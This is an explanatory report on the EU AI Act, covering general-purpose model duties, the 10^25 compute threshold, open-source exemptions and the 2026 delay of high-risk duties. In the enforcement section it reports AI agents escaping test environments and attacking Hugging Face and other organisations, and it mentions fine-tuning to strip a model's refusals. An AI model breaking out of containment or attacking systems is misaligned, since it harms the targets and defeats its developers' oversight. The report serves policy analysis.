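The other side argued that without duties on model developers, the work of compliance would fall on their customers. If 200 small firms build hiring tools on one company's model, each firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must know where the training data came from and what biases it might contain. Only the model's developer knows, and it has little commercial reason to tell them. At €2,763 per system, the 2021 estimate for meeting the data requirement, the 200 firms could spend about €550,000 investigating the same data and might still not get an answer.

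Even with the developer's documentation, each firm would have to test its own tool, because the developer can't foresee every product. A model that treats people fairly in general conversation may still rank CVs unfairly. This is a reason to divide the duties between the developer and its customers, and both the Council and Parliament said they wanted a fairer division. But the developer isn't always the larger company. In 2023 Mistral was a start-up, and a bank building a chatbot on its model could have been many times larger.

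The three governments' principle has a bigger problem with risks that don't come from any listed use. If someone gets a model to find security flaws and attack a hospital's computers, there may be no business using the model, such as a hiring firm or bank, that could have prevented it. In that case, the safeguards have to be in the model or in how its developer controls access to it.

### The December compromise

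The Spanish Presidency of the Council tried to combine the two institutions' plans. France, Germany and Italy still did not support its approach shortly before ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. The main proposals were:

| Text | Duties for all developers covered | Extra duties for powerful models |
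| --- | --- | --- |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, with details from the Commission later | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Requirements in the law itself | None |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | A model card and a code of conduct | None |
| Presidency, 28 November 2023 | Evaluation, documentation, copyright rules, marking of AI output | Above 10^26 operations in training, or 10,000 business users in the EU |
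| Draft of 6 December 2023 | Documentation and copyright rules | Above 10^25 operations in training |

The last two rows show a trade that greatly affected the final law. The Presidency's draft would have required every developer to evaluate its model. The later *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) required this only for models with systemic risk, but it lowered the threshold for that group by a factor of ten. Most developers therefore got lighter duties, but more of them risked getting the heavy ones.

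The final trilogue began at 3pm on 6 December, and negotiators settled the issue within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed over the codes of conduct. It was right about the main dispute, because the duties are binding and developers can be fined for breaking them. But the three governments also got some of what they wanted. Developers can use a *code of practice*, written with industry's help, to show that they comply, and much of the required documentation is what a good model card would contain.

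Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law; and
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

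EU law lets copyright holders refuse to have their work mined for data, except for scientific research, and a developer must find and respect these refusals. The December draft applied this even to models trained outside the EU, so that nobody could gain an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. The summary of training data will be less useful to individual authors, because it has to name the main collections but needn't be technically detailed. A novelist may learn that a developer used a large archive of books without learning whether her own book was in it.

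Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on from attackers.

### How much computing is 10^25 operations?

An operation here is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers often estimate the total for training a language model with a simple formula:

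operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Tokens* are the words and pieces of words in the training text, counted again each time the model reads them. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Three invented models show where the two proposed thresholds fall:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
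| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The Council of the EU had authorised its negotiators to accept a threshold of 10^26 operations, while Parliament initially wanted a figure below 10^25. The difference in cost is large. Suppose that a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice and costs €2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 10,000 such chips about 29 days and cost about €14 million. Reaching 10^26 would take them 290 days and cost about €140 million. A well-funded European start-up could afford the first but would find it much harder to afford the second. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reported that France still thought the agreed threshold too low in early 2024,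 before it gave way and governments approved the text unanimously. The difference in cost may explain France's objection.

The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Better methods and data can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations. As chips get cheaper, it will also become more common for models to exceed the threshold without posing systemic risk, which under the deal depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that was close to the frontier in 2023 may be well behind it in 2026 and still be above the threshold.

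Lawmakers therefore made the threshold a presumption. A developer that reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as the quality of its training data and its number of business users. It must also adjust the threshold as technology improves. This flexibility makes the rule fairer but less predictable. France, Germany and Italy had stressed predictability in their paper, while the executives had asked for rules that a regulator could adapt as the technology changed.

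The threshold also depends on developers reporting honestly. In an open letter to EU leaders, several civil-society groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the computing figures (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### From duties to enforcement

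The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone under it for the first year. The code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of models with systemic risk to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) signed it. Meta refused, but it must still obey the law.

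The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

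By then the Commission had a concrete case to look into. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments. OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies about the attacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

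Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Act may not cover incidents during testing, a doubt raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The drafts give the Commission some support, because the Presidency's text of 28 November did not mention development here and negotiators had added it by 6 December. The companies' best reply is that Article 55 applies only to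 general-purpose models, and an unreleased model does not yet count as one. That defence would be much weaker if the agents ran on a model the company was already selling in the EU.

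## Why did open-source developers fear the Act, and what exemption did they get?

Open-source developers feared that the AI Act would hold them responsible for products they had never sold and could not control. The final Act exempts most of them from some documentation duties for general-purpose models. The bans, high-risk duties and transparency duties still apply, and developers lose the exemption if they charge for a model or if it poses systemic risk.

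### A product without a manufacturer

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the code. Sharing an AI model takes more than sharing its code, because the model's behaviour also depends on its *weights* (the numbers set during training) and its training data.

More than 1,200 researchers, for example, spent a year on the open language model BLOOM, working in over 30 groups and using a French public supercomputer, according to *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI, which trains open language models itself, published this position paper in July 2023 with GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future. Other researchers have since adapted BLOOM to new languages and built a chatbot on it. They did not need a contract with its developers because the licence already allowed this.

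A product-safety law is written for a provider who decides what a product is for, monitors how it performs and can recall it. It is hard to say which of BLOOM's 1,200 researchers would be that provider, and none of them controls the copies on other people's computers. Open-source licences also usually disclaim liability, so that a volunteer who fixes a bug doesn't become responsible for every product containing the fix.

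In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) later tried to settle who the provider is. If a developer uploads its model to a public site, the provider is the developer, not the site. In a collaboration, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the group itself. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, spent nearly three years without a legal entity, so under these guidelines one of its organisers might have been personally responsible for its models.

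### Liability, paperwork and concentration

Alex Engler made the case against regulating open models in Brookings' *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), when the Council was still drafting its position. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Council's draft would put duties on general-purpose models as soon as developers released them, even free of charge.
2. Developers who publish a model cannot monitor or prevent misuse of it.
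3. The draft's two exemptions would not help. One covered models used only for research, but open-source developers want people to use what they build. The other required developers to ban misuse and also prevent it.
4. Regulators might therefore penalise the developers. After a disaster, the company that built the harmful product might also sue them to shift the blame.
5. Some developers would stop releasing models. A few large companies would then have more power over AI, and the public would know less about how it works.
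6. The duties are unnecessary, because the Act already covers any model that someone uses for hiring or in a dangerous product.

The fourth step combines the risk of fines with the smaller risk of lawsuits. Regulators can fine developers for breaking the Act, so volunteers have reason to fear a duty they cannot meet. A lawsuit is less likely because the Act gives nobody a right to compensation. As EleutherAI and its partners pointed out, lawmakers were also writing exemptions for open-source software into the EU's product liability rules at the time. Still, a developer who had broken the Act would be in a weaker position in court. The last step is right about hiring tools but doesn't address cyberattacks, and neither does the 2023 paper by France, Germany and Italy.

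The July 2023 paper was more concerned with paperwork. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) introduced it with a warning that the Act might treat open-source projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems". Parliament had just adopted its rules for foundation models, and the six organisations objected to four of them in particular:

- A quality management system needs a definite final product and staff who know the law. Volunteer projects typically have neither.
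- Hiring independent auditors is expensive, and anyone can already inspect an open model.
- Only the owner of the computers can measure how much energy the training used. EleutherAI said elsewhere that EleutherAI's cloud providers regarded some of this information as proprietary.
- Developers would have to keep documents for ten years, but a loose group of volunteers may not last that long.

All but one of these objections are stronger than a complaint about cost, because some projects could not have complied however much money they had. The objection about auditors is weaker, because a model being open to inspection doesn't mean anyone has inspected it.

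The six organisations accepted basic duties on data, documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models on the market, including open ones, and proposed stricter duties for models that were commercial or above some threshold. The final Act also has two levels of duties, but it requires less of small open models than the organisations had offered to accept.

LAION, a non-profit that publishes large sets of training data, was more concerned about market concentration. In April 2023 it sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which argues that "one size fits all" rules would favour large companies with closed models and leave Europe dependent on a few foreign suppliers. Its supporters included Robin Rombach, who helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion. The letter doesn't estimate how many projects the rules would stop, but it is plausible that they would stop some,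 because a volunteer project has no sales to cover its compliance costs.

Both documents also argue that openness makes AI safer. The July paper gives the example of Lensa, a photo app that produced sexualised pictures of women. A reporter searched the public training data behind it and found images that encouraged this. Nobody outside the company could have done that with a closed model. But Lensa was built on Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on LAION's data, so openness had also helped to spread the problem.

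### From no exemption to three

The first three rows of the table follow EleutherAI and its partners' account of the drafts.

| Text | Open-source systems and components | Open general-purpose or foundation models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 proposal | No exemption, but components had no duties until someone built them into a regulated system | No separate rules |
| Council, December 2022 | Exempt if made for research | Covered, "including as open source software" |
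| Parliament, June 2023 | Components exempt unless supplied commercially; banned, high-risk and transparency uses still covered | Apparently excluded from the exemption |
| Act, 2024 | Systems exempt unless banned, high-risk or subject to transparency duties | Exempt from some documentation unless they pose systemic risk |

Parliament's exemption therefore seemed to leave out the models developers worried about most. In other respects it was more generous than the final Act. One of Parliament's recitals said putting a component in an open repository did not count as placing it on the market. The final text, on the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, says only that doing so does not in itself count as making money from the component. The Commission's guidelines list uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

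The final Act has three separate exemptions:

- *Systems.* Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with the exceptions in the table.
- *Tools and components.* Under Article 25(4), a company that builds a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will provide. People who publish tools or components under an open licence don't have to sign such agreements, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.
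- *General-purpose models.* Under Article 53(2), developers of open models need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) also frees developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

The exemption for systems achieves the least, although it sounds the broadest, because a system that is not banned, high-risk or subject to transparency duties has almost no duties anyway beyond staff training. The exemption for models helps developers more. For example, it removes the duty to report energy use, which EleutherAI could not have fully met.

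Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. *Recital 104* of the Act, on the European Commission's website, explains that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

### What counts as free and open-source?

The guidelines of July 2025 are not binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. To qualify for the exemption, a general-purpose model needs a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. According to the Commission, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires anyone with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. A licence may still require people to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms.

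Restrictions meant to prevent harm are harder to judge. One paragraph of the guidelines rules out all limits on use except those on credit and sharing terms, while another allows proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. This conflict might affect BLOOM's "Responsible AI License". Because the second paragraph is more specific, a narrow ban on weapons development, for example, should be acceptable, but a long list of forbidden uses might not be.

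A developer loses the exemption by charging for the model, even indirectly. This includes requiring users to buy support to get access, or offering the model only on a website that charges or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data generally ends the exemption too. Optional support, plug-ins and premium versions are allowed as long as the model itself remains free. Dealings between microenterprises, the smallest category of business, do not count as making money from the model.

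Finally, the developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, including its abilities and limits. Exempt developers therefore still have to document their models to some extent, but they do so publicly.

Developers can claim the exemption without publishing their training data, and this is the main dispute about the word "open". inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's definition "minimalist" because it does not guarantee that outsiders can see the data or reproduce the model. The July 2023 paper supports this criticism, since it explains that access to the finished system is not enough to understand how an AI model works. However, a stricter definition would have denied the exemption to developers who cannot legally republish copyrighted books or personal data, however much else they shared.

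### A face-matching library, a hiring tool and a very large model

Suppose a volunteer publishes a *library*, code for other programmers to build on, that estimates whether two photographs show the same person. The library is a component rather than a complete system or a general-purpose model, so she has no duties under the Act. If a security company uses it to recognise people in crowds, the company is the provider of a high-risk system and cannot demand a written agreement from her. Recital 89 of the Act only encourages developers like her to publish documentation such as a model card.

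If she also publishes a finished program for finding wanted people in a crowd, the open licence no longer protects her, because the program is a complete system with a high-risk purpose. She could argue that her hobby is not a commercial activity, but this defence would fail if she supplied the program directly to a police force. If the program built its database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet, it would be banned.

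Suppose a small firm downloads an open language model, trains it further on 200,000 CVs and sells the result as a tool for ranking job applicants. From December 2027, the firm must meet all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. It could not avoid them by giving the tool away under an open licence.

The extra training would not normally also make the firm the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, that happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Because the model stays the same size, the firm can roughly estimate this share by comparing the amounts of training text. If the original training covered 10 trillion tokens and each CV has 1,000, the firm's 200,000 CVs add 200 million tokens, or one 50,000th of the original amount.

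The firm's bigger problem is getting information about the original model. Article 53(2) exempts the model's developer from writing documentation for companies that build on it. But the open-source exception in Article 25(4), on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25(4) therefore requires the developer to sign an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on its model. A developer whose model has been downloaded 100,000 times could hardly do that, and may not know who the firms are.

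CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) exists so that companies relying on others' components can fully comply with the Act. That purpose supports the literal reading, but a court might decide that Article 53(2) is the more specific rule, or accept standard terms published with the model. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the things a supplier may provide but left the exception unchanged, so the conflict remains.

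Finally, suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters and publishes the weights under a fully open licence. The model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the company has the same duties as a developer of a closed model unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. It should do most of the safety work before release, because if the Commission asked it to recall the model, it could not delete the copies other people had downloaded.

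Someone might then retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. If this took 10 million tokens, it would need about 6 × 10^18 operations, which is less than a millionth of the computing used to train the original model and far below the one-third mark. The person would probably not become a provider, even though the change could matter more for safety than a much larger one. They could still count as one under the guidelines, because the one-third mark is only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's abilities or risks. Even then, the Commission would have to identify the person before it could enforce the rules.

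### Can anyone take back an open model?

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that the case for open-source software does not apply to open weights. Developers cannot recall weights once they are public, the safeguards are easy to remove, and thousands of altered versions are already circulating.

Developers reply that openness is a safeguard. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) compares open models to the Linux operating system, where people worldwide look for weaknesses and fix them quickly. This is a good answer for flaws that users want fixed. A hospital will install an update that closes a security hole in Linux, and a company that learns its model is biased can switch to a better one. But someone who wants a model for cyberattacks will keep the old version. The developer of a closed model can at least block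 that person's account.

The two sides are closer on the largest models. In its April letter, LAION asked for the highest-risk systems to be tested in secure facilities under public oversight, and the July paper accepted stricter duties for models above a threshold. Dangerous models below the threshold are a harder problem, because they can qualify for the exemption until the Commission designates them as a systemic risk, and by then their weights may already be public.

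The other worry is that companies will call their models open to avoid their duties. The final Act gives them little reason to do this, because a company that qualifies is excused from some documentation but has to let competitors use and resell its model for free. The exemption is more useful to a company that plans to publish its weights anyway but wants to disclose as little as possible about its training data. That company must still publish a summary of the data, but it can keep some details secret.

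### How open developers have fared

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* says that many of the practices the Act requires are already common among open-source developers. EleutherAI, for example, had thoroughly documented its 800-gigabyte training set before the Act existed. The guide's claim applies less to developers who have kept no record of their data.

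Some European developers have continued to release models. In September 2025, a month after the duties began, the Latvian company Tilde launched an open language model with 30 billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape*. Training took 2 million hours of chip time on LUMI, a public European supercomputer. Even if each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, that would be about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Such a model can therefore qualify for the exemption if its licence qualifies. Public computing, which LAION had also requested in 2023, probably helped Tilde more than the exemption did.

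LAION's concern about dependence on foreign suppliers still applies, since the Centre for Future Generations describes today's open models as mostly Chinese. The Act's duties alone cannot explain why most are Chinese, because Chinese developers that offer models in the EU have the same duties and can use the same exemption.

The open-source groups have also moved on to other requests. Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to EU leaders, asks for easier access to public data and more support for open-source developers from existing EU bodies, including supervisory authorities. The signatories include Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and LAION, which all worked on the July 2023 paper.

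## Why were the high-risk duties postponed before they applied?

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards, guidelines and national authorities that companies would need were late, and partly because EU leaders had decided to cut regulation. Under the 2024 text, the duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment that moved them to December 2027 entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date.

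### The missing standards

A company can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, but it then has to decide for itself what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is, for example, and hope that inspectors agree. A standard removes much of that risk, though only at the end of a procedure that the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, describes as follows:

1. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation for a standard.
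2. The organisation develops it.
3. The Commission reviews the result.
4. If the Commission approves, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Only then does the presumption of compliance begin.

The Commission sent its request to two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, according to EPRS, the Parliament's research service. That was seven months before negotiators agreed on the Act, so the standards writers began with a legal text that was still changing. They missed their first deadline, in April 2025. In June the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

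The first standard, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It mainly concerns Article 17, on quality management systems, although the two organisations announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". The provider of a CV-ranking tool can now build such a system and know that it probably meets that article's requirements, but still has no cited standard for risk management or logging.

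Missing standards are a bigger problem for companies that must use a notified body without them, such as makers of face-recognition software or of toys containing high-risk AI. The original deadlines could have kept good products from these companies off the market. The provider of the ranking tool may assess its own product with or without standards, so it would mostly have faced uncertainty and extra cost.

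Notified bodies were also behind schedule. The amendment allows bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them too, if they meet certain conditions and apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

National governments were slow to designate the authorities that supervise AI, even though the Act's governance chapter had applied since August 2025. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems three and a half months late. According to EPRS, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel thinks that writing such guidelines takes too long and favours established companies. The lack of support was a real reason for delay, but the Commission and the governments had caused much of that lack.

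The way the standards are made is also in dispute. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness could slow the work further. But standards for high-risk AI will influence how companies test for discrimination, so there is more reason for public scrutiny of them than of standards for simple parts such as screws.

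### The push to cut regulation

In a 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned that excessive regulation can put European companies at a disadvantage. He called for simpler EU law, with special consideration for small and medium-sized firms. The Commission adopted similar goals in February 2025. That October the European Council, made up of the national leaders, asked the Commission for "further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital rules.

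Draghi's warning, as EPRS quotes it, is about regulation in general. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so they could have hurt companies only through the cost of preparing for them or the fear of what they would require.

The Commission consulted the public on its digital package from 16 September to 14 October 2025. Several business representatives asked for later high-risk deadlines, while non-governmental organisations and private citizens opposed a delay. Smaller companies mostly wanted guidance, practical tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Their request best addressed the practical problem, because a later deadline gives a small firm more time but no help in working out what to do.

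The Commission published its proposal on 19 November, 36 days after the consultation closed. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature". That reason is hard to accept for a proposal that could postpone the central part of the law by 16 months. Parliament had also asked in September for impact assessments of all legislative proposals. But the original deadline was less than nine months away, and a full assessment might have taken much of that time.

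The Commission did estimate how much companies would save in administrative costs each year:

| Change proposed in November 2025 | Estimated saving a year |
| --- | --- |
| Ending companies' duty to ensure staff AI literacy | €222.75 million |
| Later dates for the high-risk duties | €68 million to €204 million |
| Extending small firms' relief to small mid-caps | €2.5 million |
| All changes to the AI Act | Up to €429.5 million |

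The first and third rows add up to €225.25 million, which is probably where Eunews got the €225 million it attributed to simpler rules for smaller firms. That would explain why the figure looked too high for savings on documents. Nearly all of it would have come from the literacy duty. Commission staff also conceded, in a document accompanying the proposal, that several compliance costs could be higher than estimated in 2021.

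### A moving date or a fixed one

The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to its own decision that companies had enough support to comply, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. The duties would begin six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. If the Commission made no such decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

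If the Commission had declared the support adequate on 1 October 2026, the provider of the ranking tool would have had to comply by 1 April 2027. If it had waited until March 2027, the deadline would have been in September. Official guidance could count as support even without harmonised standards. Companies therefore faced what CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* calls "a moving target".

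Industry groups disagreed about this plan:

- SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates tied to the standards and official guidance.
- Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, also wanted a link to the standards, but asked for a full year after they were in place.
- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates, and named the two that the Commission had proposed as the latest possible.

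The Council and Parliament both chose the fixed dates in March 2026. Both were concerned that the Commission's plan would leave companies unsure when the rules would take effect, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The fixed dates gave companies certainty but left the people the duties protect worse off, because the longest possible delay would now apply in every case. Even if all the standards had been ready by the end of 2026, the duties would not have applied until December 2027.

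| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council and Parliament, March 2026 | Final amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the high-risk duties | Depends on the Commission's decision, with latest dates | Fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| Registration of systems exempt as minor tasks | Abolished | Kept in a simpler form | Kept in a simpler form |
| Staff AI literacy | The Commission and member states promote it | Parliament: companies must support it | Companies must support it |
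| Extra time to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six months | Council: six months; Parliament: three | Four months |
| AI-generated sexual images without consent | No new ban | New ban | New ban |

On 7 May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to amend the Act. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the changes the first amendments since the Act was adopted. The negotiators also agreed to remove machinery from the Act's direct scope and narrow the definition of "safety component".

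Sources give different dates for the amendment's adoption because the process had several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, whereas the original Act took 20 days.

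A company preparing for August 2026 therefore had no legal certainty until the last week of July. It could reasonably have relied on the deal from May, but if it had stopped preparing in November 2025, when there was only a proposal, it would have risked the two institutions not agreeing in time.

### What moved and what stayed

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
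| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on certain AI-generated sexual material | None | 2 December 2026 |
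| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The EU postponed only part of the Act. On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules already in force, along with the new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Systems new to the market that generate images or text had to mark their output from that day, and only those already on sale got the extra four months.

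The later date for sandboxes could leave small firms little time to test their products under a regulator's guidance. Some may have to wait until August 2027 for a sandbox in their country, four months before the Annex III duties begin.

### Products released before the deadline

The delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months because of a rule in Article 111. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act set the cut-off for this exemption at August 2026. By moving the date, lawmakers extended the exemption to every high-risk system released during the extra months.

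If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the cut-off, the exemption lets it keep selling that type and model without extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. The European Parliament and Council explained this in a recital.

Suppose one company releases a CV-ranking tool on 1 December 2027 and a competitor releases a similar one on 3 December. The competitor must test for bias, keep technical documentation and assess its product before selling it. The first company can keep selling its tool to new customers without doing any of this, and employers that use the tool are also exempt from the high-risk duties. The exemption ends in August 2030 if the tool is meant for public authorities, but has no end date for private employers.

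The exemption may not last long for software that companies update every few weeks, since one of those updates may well count as a significant change. But it gives providers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if a redesigned one would treat applicants more fairly. It also gives them a reason to release products just before December 2027.

### A softer duty to train staff

Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The Commission proposed ending this duty and having governments and the Commission itself promote literacy instead. The duty had applied since February 2025, so ending it was one of the few changes that relieved companies of something they already had to do.

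Under the compromise, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and member states must help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

An employer whose recruiters use a chatbot to write job advertisements could probably meet the new Article 4 duty with a short course and some written advice. The employer would not have broken the article if one recruiter still believed everything the chatbot wrote. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked more directly whether the training had worked.

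The data-protection authorities opposed the Commission's plan to change the AI literacy duty, and an association of European doctors wanted to keep the requirement of a sufficient level of literacy. Lawmakers replied in the recitals that strict obligations do not suit every kind of company and burden small ones in particular. That argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses AI to write its menu, but weaker for a hospital, where a doctor who trusts a wrong answer can injure a patient. The softer rule also applies to employers and public bodies that use Annex III systems until December 2027, when a stricter duty under Article 26 will require whoever oversees such a system to have the necessary training.

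Under the compromise, companies will also save less than the €222.75 million a year the Commission had promised, because that figure assumed they would have no literacy duty.

### Was the delay justified?

Shortly before the proposal came out, civil-society groups and trade unions called on the EU to halt "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act and other digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl later described the package as "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". They objected to the delay, to the wider use of sensitive data in bias checks and to the plan to stop registering exempt systems. The consumer organisation BEUC had similar objections.

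Lobbying probably influenced the result. Industry groups asked for a delay and got one, with the dates that CCIA had named. But those were also the latest dates the Commission itself had proposed, and the standards were plainly missing. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. CCIA had asked for a year to start marking AI-generated content, and lawmakers allowed four months. The telecommunications associations wanted exempt systems left out of the public database, and lawmakers kept them in.

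The civil-society groups are right that the delay leaves people with less protection. Suppose a ranking tool unfairly rejects a disabled applicant in early 2027. Discrimination and data-protection law still protect her. But under the AI Act the employer does not yet have to tell her that it used a high-risk system, and the provider does not yet have to look for bias or keep the records that could help her prove it. If the duties had begun on time, she might still have gone unprotected in a country with no working authority, but careful companies would have followed the law anyway.

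A narrower delay would have answered much of this criticism. An employer can tell applicants that software is ranking them without waiting for a technical standard. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for simple duties like this one and postponed only those on accuracy, data and testing. Employers would still have needed to know which systems are high-risk, but the Act itself made clear that a tool that ranks job applicants is. Instead, lawmakers postponed the duties of providers and deployers together.

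Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment from the opposite side, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act over-regulates AI and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment did little about either problem. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

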